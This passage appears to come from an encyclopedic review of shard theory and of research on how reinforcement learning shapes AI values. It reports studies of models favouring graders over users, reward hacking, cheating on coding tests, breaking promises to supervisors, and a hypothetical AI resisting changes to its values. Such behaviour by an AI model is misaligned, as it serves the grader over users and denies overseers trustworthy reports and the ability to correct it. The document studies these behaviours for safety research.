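In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reported a way to measure this. A model that follows its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, is hard to tell from one that serves its users, because the two usually behave alike. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

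gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. For the main coding results, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting, so that results stay comparable even for styles that start out very common or very rare. They use two opposing preferences because a model told only one party's preference can infer that another party shares it. When told that European law required a certain style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. The researchers checked the two-sided version on three models trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to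 please.

They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later copies sided with the grader more. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. An earlier copy broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

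These results lean towards Chan's view, but they don't settle Turner's estimates, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also measured it mostly on coding tasks, and note that the same model might think about graders there and rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. A shard would depend on context in the same way. Shard theory can also explain where a grader-shard comes from. Unlike the baby, who never thought about her reward circuit before sipping the juice, a language model has read about graders before reinforcement learning begins. The two copies of o3 openly reasoned about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. If such thoughts lead to higher scores, credit assignment can strengthen them. The results therefore count against Turner's prediction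 about reward more than against the account of learning behind it.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One student project on a different model is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

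Other researchers have begun to supply the mechanism that Turner asked for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation states that the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a fraction p of a model's outputs show some trait, the covariance is

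p(1 − p) × (average success with the trait − average success without it).

At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, so the trait spreads roughly 25 times more slowly at first. At p = 0 it cannot spread at all, however useful it would be. The paper's experiment varied how common a trait was and how strongly it was linked to reward. Likewise, traits linked to reward became more common, except where no output showed them.

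This is a mathematical version of the wolves' problem. It also shows that Chan's argument works once some outputs already display reward-seeking, because selection can then act on it. Chan and Turner had touched on this exception in their discussion, where they noted that if a trait visibly varies, some mechanism for producing it must exist.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine whether varied tasks help reward-seeking spread. In the model, an agent can approach each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Practice at guessing what a grader will reward carries over to other tasks, so adding tasks can give reward-seeking an advantage even if it starts out rare. In the simulations, the rarer it was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be before it became dominant. Chan made a similar claim in 2022, and the model adds an account of when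 it should hold. The result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, which nobody had yet measured.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a more general framework, which divides the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. Most arguments about why traits spread, including Chan's and Turner's, have been qualitative, and the researchers hope that such measurements will let people test them.

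However, goals other than reward would also do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that training should favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Designers can also adjust the training so that good motivations score nearly as well. One method, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training to permit behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating.

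### An AI that values diamonds

In October 2022 Turner described how designers might use shard theory to give an AI a particular value. His example was a problem posed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is much easier to define than human flourishing, so the problem isolates the difficulty of giving an AI any chosen goal.

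Turner's AI first learns by prediction and by imitating people, which gives it a concept of diamonds and many useful skills. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks that range from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes in the real world. Each time the AI completes a task, it ends up near a diamond and receives reward. If this works, the reward strengthens computations that use the diamond concept, and they grow into a diamond-shard.

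Eventually the AI understands that further training could change its values. If it bases its decisions mainly on how many diamonds will result, it will avoid losing interest in diamonds, because it predicts that this would lead to fewer of them. Its shards finally settle on a stable set of goals through what Turner calls a "values handshake", and the AI devotes a large share of its efforts to diamonds.

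Nate Soares of MIRI replied that month with four objections. First, Soares argued that the plan would produce an unintelligent robot that walks towards diamonds. He added that tasks hard enough to require real thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the chess games and mazes already require thought, and agreed that the AI would acquire other shards too. He also suggested that reinforcement learning might rearrange the skills the AI had learned by imitating people, and so make it better than them. He compared this to simple statistical formulas, which often beat human experts at using the factors that the experts identified.

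Soares also doubted that the AI would learn to value diamonds at all. It might value glittering things, or stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond rather than having diamonds exist. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but asked why the AI would value these things instead of diamonds rather than in addition to them. Turner thought fairly simple changes to the training might solve the problem, but didn't show that they would.

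The third objection was that an AI's values could change unpredictably once it began to reflect on them. Soares gave the example of people who would be psychologically unable to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but could still drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed the conflict, they might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they needn't care so much about the people they can see.

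Finally, Soares said that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI wanted to learn how to aim an AI at one exact target, and would learn little about that from building an AI that made some diamonds while doing much else. Turner had not claimed to solve MIRI's version, and considered it a poor choice because an agent that maximises a single quantity is probably very hard to build. Turner added that instructions can be useful even if nobody fully understands the result. "Use deep learning" was good advice for computer vision even though nobody could say how the resulting networks would recognise a cat.

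### What reflection does to shards

Soares raised the third objection, which is the hardest to answer. He pointed out that the most strongly felt value may not survive reflection. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slight unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Turner replied that the enjoyment loses because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness, which the reflective parts of the mind support. By contrast, a wish for diamonds and a wish for staples mostly compete for materials, so an agent with both can compromise by using each comet for whichever it suits better.

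This depends on the diamond-shard influencing the AI when it reflects. One commenter thought that shards closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or gaining power, would have an advantage during reflection. The AI might see its other shards as mere urges to manage, as a person can want ice cream without thinking that eating it is morally important. Another commenter suggested training the AI on reflection too, by rewarding it when it reflects and decides in favour of diamonds. But that again raises the question of whether the AI has come to care about diamonds or about giving the answer that earns reward.

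Chan gave a simple model of how some shards could take over. Each shard has a score, and the agent follows shard i with a probability given by the softmax formula:

P(i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all shards).

If two shards both score 1, each steers half the time. If training raises one of them to 4, it steers e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) of the time, or about 95%. The other shard loses influence even though its score hasn't fallen, because it never gets reinforced. This could happen to a sweet-shard in someone who has learned to avoid the sweets aisle. Chan was unsure whether real shards would compete like this or gradually merge. In either case, the model gives no reason to expect the diamond-shard to be the one that rises.

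Richard Ngo and others have objected that shard theory does not explain how simple shards turn into a rational agent. The juice story describes the first stage, when the shards are reflexes. Soares's objection concerns the stage between that one and the last, which the values handshake describes, when the shards can understand an agreement and predict its consequences.

Humans are the only available example, and readers of the exchange disagreed about what that example shows. One argued that people still want children despite intelligence, education and contraception, even though evolution gave them only loosely related drives, such as wanting sex and wanting to keep their children safe. Another replied that educated and wealthy people tend to have fewer children, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants at all. Both facts are compatible with Turner's hope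 that a value can survive reflection, but the lower birth rates suggest that the value may be fulfilled much less than its designer intended.

### Predicting the result

Even if values do survive reflection, designers still need to know which rewards produce which values. Thomas Kwa described a possible alignment plan based on shard theory and argued that this was one of its weakest points, because researchers understand little about how rewards create shards and would struggle to predict which values result. Chan thought a suitable training schedule must exist in principle but would be hard to find, and offered some evidence from tiny networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. These networks solve the problem using a few wave frequencies. Chan trained four of them with the same data and settings but different random starting points. They settled on different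 frequencies, and three of the networks used four main frequencies while one used three.

All four networks learned to add, and the frequencies they used to do it are not values. But if chance can affect how a network solves such a simple problem, designers may need to do more than choose the rewards carefully. One commenter proposed training a million AIs with different reward systems and learning from the results, but then noted that the AIs that seemed best might only be better at lying.

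Charlie Steiner argued that alignment plans based on shard theory leave important choices to the designers. Human values vary with upbringing and circumstances, so the goal of giving an AI human values does not specify which experiences the AI should have or how it should resolve conflicts between the values it acquires.

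## Tests in trained networks and influence on later research

Turner's team first looked for shards in a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Turner supervised the project through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. The team chose it because it sometimes steered the mouse to the wrong place, and because people can easily see where the mouse is heading.

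### Cheese or corner

The mouse can move in four directions or stay still. During training, reaching the cheese ended the episode with a reward of 10. The network controlling the mouse has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, always putting the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. For most of each journey, heading for the cheese therefore also meant heading for the corner.

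Mini and colleagues then tested the mouse with cheese anywhere in the maze. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the usual block and the mouse came to a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model reached 82.4% using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The distance from the cheese to the corner had the largest effect in an earlier version of the analysis. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the top right in one maze and ignored cheese two squares from its starting point in another.

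The last of these, straight-line distance, matters most for shard theory. Because of the walls, it is a poor guide to how soon the mouse could reach the cheese, so an agent that only weighed reward against delay would ignore it. Yet the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Turner had proposed this test before the project began, reasoning that cheese nearby in the picture should activate cheese-seeking more strongly.

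Once the team controlled for the other distances, the mouse favoured cheese less at forks near the top-right corner, where it had received its rewards, than at forks farther away. This also contradicted their expectations, and they said they didn't fully understand why it happened. The mouse often stopped well short of the corner too, so "get cheese" and "go to the corner" don't completely describe what it had learned.

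### Editing the mouse's target

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, known as channels. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which the high values moved whenever the cheese was moved. To test these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but apparently carry other information too.

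The researchers then changed a single number out of 32,768. One of the eleven, channel 55, normally has a value of about 0.6 where the cheese is. Setting one of its values to 5.5 somewhere else often sent the mouse there instead. To measure the effect, they took the direct path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n moves:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

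On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At a score of 0.647, the mouse takes a direct ten-step route without a pause or wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). The edits worked best for squares near the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking circuits that the team didn't find.

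A second method used the whole layer. The team recorded its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes.

Adding the cheese vector, however, did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, and its effect shouldn't have depended on location. Subtracting it seems mostly to have hidden the cheese from the mouse. One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation and not just as information about where the cheese is. In shard theory, that information would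 belong to the world model, not to a shard. The team said they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used these channels.

### Did they find shards?

Turner thought the results supported shard theory. He had expected the network to have several goals that were active in different contexts, and its reward history to help predict which goal would control its behavior. He had also expected each goal to consist of smaller parts that researchers could manipulate separately. He cited channels 55 and 42, which had different effects when the team edited them.

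The evidence for context-dependent goals is good, at least for this kind of network. The behavioural findings mostly held in more than a dozen other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. The evidence that shard theory in particular explains these findings is weaker. Shard theory did predict the straight-line effect, but the network's layers process neighbouring parts of the picture together, which could make visual closeness matter even if shard theory is wrong.

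Experiments on the mouse also can't test the more ambitious parts of the theory. It has one source of reward, no memory and no evident planning, so there are no plans for shards to bid on. It also can't reflect on its goals, and Soares expected Turner's diamond plan to go wrong when the AI reflected on its own.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* later examined the same network and found that many channels in its last convolutional layer correspond to a direction, such as "go up". When the cheese was outside the usual block, these channels often pointed towards the corner instead. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to an agent with several targets. That agent relied on "spatial gating" rather than specialised channels to choose between them. Strongly negative activations marked regions of interest and became much more positive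 as the agent collected the items. If shards exist in such an agent, researchers may not be able to find them by looking for one channel per goal.

Some small networks do plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of its channels represent the directions it plans to push a box. Learned weights extend these plans forwards and backwards, and a winner-takes-all mechanism chooses between competing paths. This is closer to bidding than anything in the maze network, but the competing paths serve the same kind of goal, not different values.

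### From the cheese vector to steering language models

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values. He and several colleagues tried it that spring on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) sets out the method. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. If these are h₊ and h₋, the researcher adds a multiple of their difference to the model's activations h on some new text:

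h + c × (h₊ − h₋).

The number c controls the strength, and the model needs no further training. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes its text more positive. The paper cites the maze experiment as a reason to expect the middle layers to work best, which they did.

It is less clear how much shard theory contributed to this work. MATS's *Team Shard*, the page on which Turner and the researcher Alex Cloud recruit new mentees, credits the theory with helping to produce steering vectors. Turner has also said that he wouldn't have attempted the maze project without it. But the immediate inspiration for the cheese vector was other researchers' work on a "truth vector" in language models, and Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already coined the term "steering vector" in 2022. The technique's success is evidence that the theory led Turner to a useful experiment, but only weak evidence that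 the theory is true, because the technique works the same way whether or not language models have shards.

Dozens of papers followed, and steering is now a standard tool in research on how models work. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what its developers had fine-tuned it on. They found that narrow training left recognisable traces even in the activations on the first few tokens of random text. But at Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried and failed to raise the benchmark scores of the company's Gemini models with steering.

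### Choosing where a network learns

Steering changes a finished network. Turner's next major project tried to control where abilities form in the first place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, start from the fact that ordinary training lets any example adjust any part of a network. Gradient routing multiplies those adjustments by a mask, m, which depends on the example. Each activation x becomes

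m × x + (1 − m) × stop(x),

where "stop" keeps the value of x but prevents training from adjusting anything through it. The sum always equals x, so the network's output doesn't change. Where m is 1, learning proceeds normally, and where m is 0, it stops.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that the word "California" could affect only one chosen number in several of its layers. Related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same number even though they had not been routed there. The researchers call this absorption, and it makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. In another experiment, they routed parts of children's stories about forests to a set of extra neurons, then deleted those neurons to remove what the model had learned about forests. When only some of the stories were labelled, this worked better than leaving the labelled ones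 out of training.

The experiment closest to shard theory used a small grid world with diamonds and ghosts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to go to both, while routing the two behaviours to separate modules. When they removed the ghost module, the agent headed for diamonds. The method worked even when only 1% of the training data was labelled. Turner's plan for a diamond-valuing AI had no way to separate a diamond-shard from its competitors. But the researchers imposed the separation themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces separate shards.

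The largest model in the paper had 0.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Turner and Cloud list gradient routing among their group's main achievements, along with a 2025 project on unlearning by distillation. In that project, researchers suppressed an unwanted ability in one model, then trained a new network to imitate that model. The new network was much harder to retrain in the unwanted ability.

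### Why the theoretical work stopped

Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022 and later gave several reasons besides burnout. AI was advancing quickly, and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He also felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that arguing online achieved little, and that people would take more interest in the theory if he first used it to do something they couldn't.

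In October 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was "broadly correct". In his restatement, a neural network computes intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Influences on the network's decisions specialise according to those abstractions, and together they produce its behaviour. He regretted not listing the theory's claims as propositions, which would have been easier to criticise, and wished he had called it the "shard frame". He also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to say what the shards of a model like Gemini would be.

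This last admission matters because language models are now the most important systems anyone might apply the theory to. Turner hoped to supervise work on a formal version, which Chan had called for in 2022. MATS lists formalising shard theory among the projects open to new researchers.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

A later experiment by Ariana Azarbal and others in Turner's group convinced Turner that one of the theory's central ideas had proved useful. The experiment, reported in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, used coding problems that a model can solve honestly or by writing code that merely passes the tests. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, and kept only honest ones. They then trained models on these 146 examples, including the reasoning but not the prompt. GPT-4o-mini cheated more after this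 training.

The written reasoning may explain the result, since about half of the examples mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner took the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In this case, training had strengthened the habit of considering a cheat along with the decision not to use it. The researchers trained the models directly on selected examples instead of giving them reward, but selecting the honest answers played a similar role.

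Readers disputed how much credit the theory deserved. One pointed out that safety researchers had worried well before 2022 about systems that get high reward for the wrong reasons. Another noted that the experiment concerns the reasoning a model writes down, while Turner's claim is about the internal computation that produces it. Training could in principle make the same words more likely through a different computation. Turner acknowledged that his prediction had been vaguer than the result. He had wondered whether models could learn to cheat even from perfect feedback, and had encouraged his group to look into it.

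The effect also depended on the model's starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the honest examples, though still more than they did after standard training. This makes sense if the examples taught models both to think about cheating and to refrain from it, because a model that already thought about cheating would mainly have learned to refrain.

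### One set of values or many?

In June 2023, the podcast host Daniel Filan published an interview with Pope that began with the question of whether superhuman AI would resemble "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a collection of desires that different contexts activate (Filan, 2023). Several later studies of language models are relevant to this question, although none of those discussed below was designed to test shard theory.

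Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a single scale that would account for the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is higher by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted such a scale better. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

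This finding is compatible with shard theory. Although the theory describes many context-bound values, Turner expects the shards in many agents to converge on something like a utility function. That compatibility also means the theory didn't predict much here. Choosing between written descriptions is also only one context, so a model could rank outcomes very consistently in a questionnaire and act on different priorities while writing code.

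Other researchers doubt that questionnaires measure stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined tests of language models' cultural values and found that the answers varied considerably with question format. This could be because the models' values depend on context, but it could equally be because the models have no firm views.

Training experiments are more informative, because they show how far a change made in one setting carries over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports such experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved results on that test but not on separate audits, much as one would expect if the training had produced a narrow habit. But teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own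 misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

Shard theory can accommodate both results. If advising someone and making one's own decision involve the same concepts, they could activate the same shard. But Anthropic could not have predicted from the theory that training a model to give advice would carry over better than training it on the test cases themselves.

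This kind of carry-over is apparently not the norm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Shard theory would predict this pattern, but so would the more ordinary observation that neural networks often learn narrower lessons than their trainers intended.
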